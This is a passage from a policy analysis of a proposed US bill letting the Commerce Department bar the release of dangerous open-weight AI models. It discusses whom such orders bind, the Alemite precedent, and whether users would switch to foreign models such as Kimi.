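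The order binds fewer people than this suggests. It covers the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A university that downloaded Model M last week and posts its own modified copy is acting independently, so the order doesn't bind it even though the copy is a covered model. Judges have long read similar words in court orders this way. In *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), a man was under an injunction, and an appeals court refused to punish his former employee for what the employee later did in his own business, because a court can't issue orders to the whole world. Commerce might try to serve the university with a separate order, but it is unclear whether someone who only fine-tunes another developer's model is a "frontier developer".

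An order issued after publication could make the developer and its partners take down their copies and slow the spread a little, but it would not remove the copies on strangers' computers. If a download site such as Hugging Face knew of the order and kept distributing the developer's files, it might well be acting in concert with the developer.

### Would people simply download a foreign model?

The bill covers developers in "foreign commerce", which appears to include Moonshot if one of its models is large enough. The Commerce Department could serve an order on the company and warn American download sites not to help it. It couldn't collect a fine in Beijing or remove the weights from a Chinese website. In practice, the bill would stop American releases much more effectively than foreign ones.

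Critics can therefore object that barring Model M would only send its users to Kimi. American companies already use Kimi models. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor built an agent using Kimi, that DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler work, and that the start-up Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate training data. On this view, an American developer would lose its market because of the order, and the public would be left with a model whose safeguards didn't stop the government's testers from developing exploits.

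The objection is right about customers, but an order is aimed at attackers. Kimi's coding scores help a programmer decide whether to switch, but they don't show whether Kimi gives an attacker as much help with a biological weapon as Model M does. If an evaluator found that it did, barring Model M would achieve very little, and Commerce should not bar it. If Kimi gave much less help, the order would keep the extra help from attackers even if every legitimate user switched. Commerce should insist on this comparison before signing an order.

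Users may also switch less readily than critics expect. CAISI found that a month after its release, an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had less than 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had at the same age. Kimi has improved greatly since then, so this is now weak evidence. A stronger reply to the critics is that publishing American weights helps foreign developers catch up, because they can study the weights and train their own models on the outputs. The rule on derived models would be almost impossible to enforce against those developers, so keeping the weights private is the only dependable way to prevent this.

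Foreign developers sometimes hold back too. Z.ai delayed releasing its weights for two weeks in August, and Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability. Both steps were voluntary and neither would satisfy a strict evaluator, but they make it less likely that a rival would rush to publish whatever the United States had barred.

The objection becomes much more serious if orders are common. One order against Model M, based on a danger that no other open model presents, wouldn't drive open development abroad, but a rule that led to orders against most strong American open models probably would. American evaluators would then have to do much of their testing in the short period between a foreign model's launch as a service and the publication of its weights.
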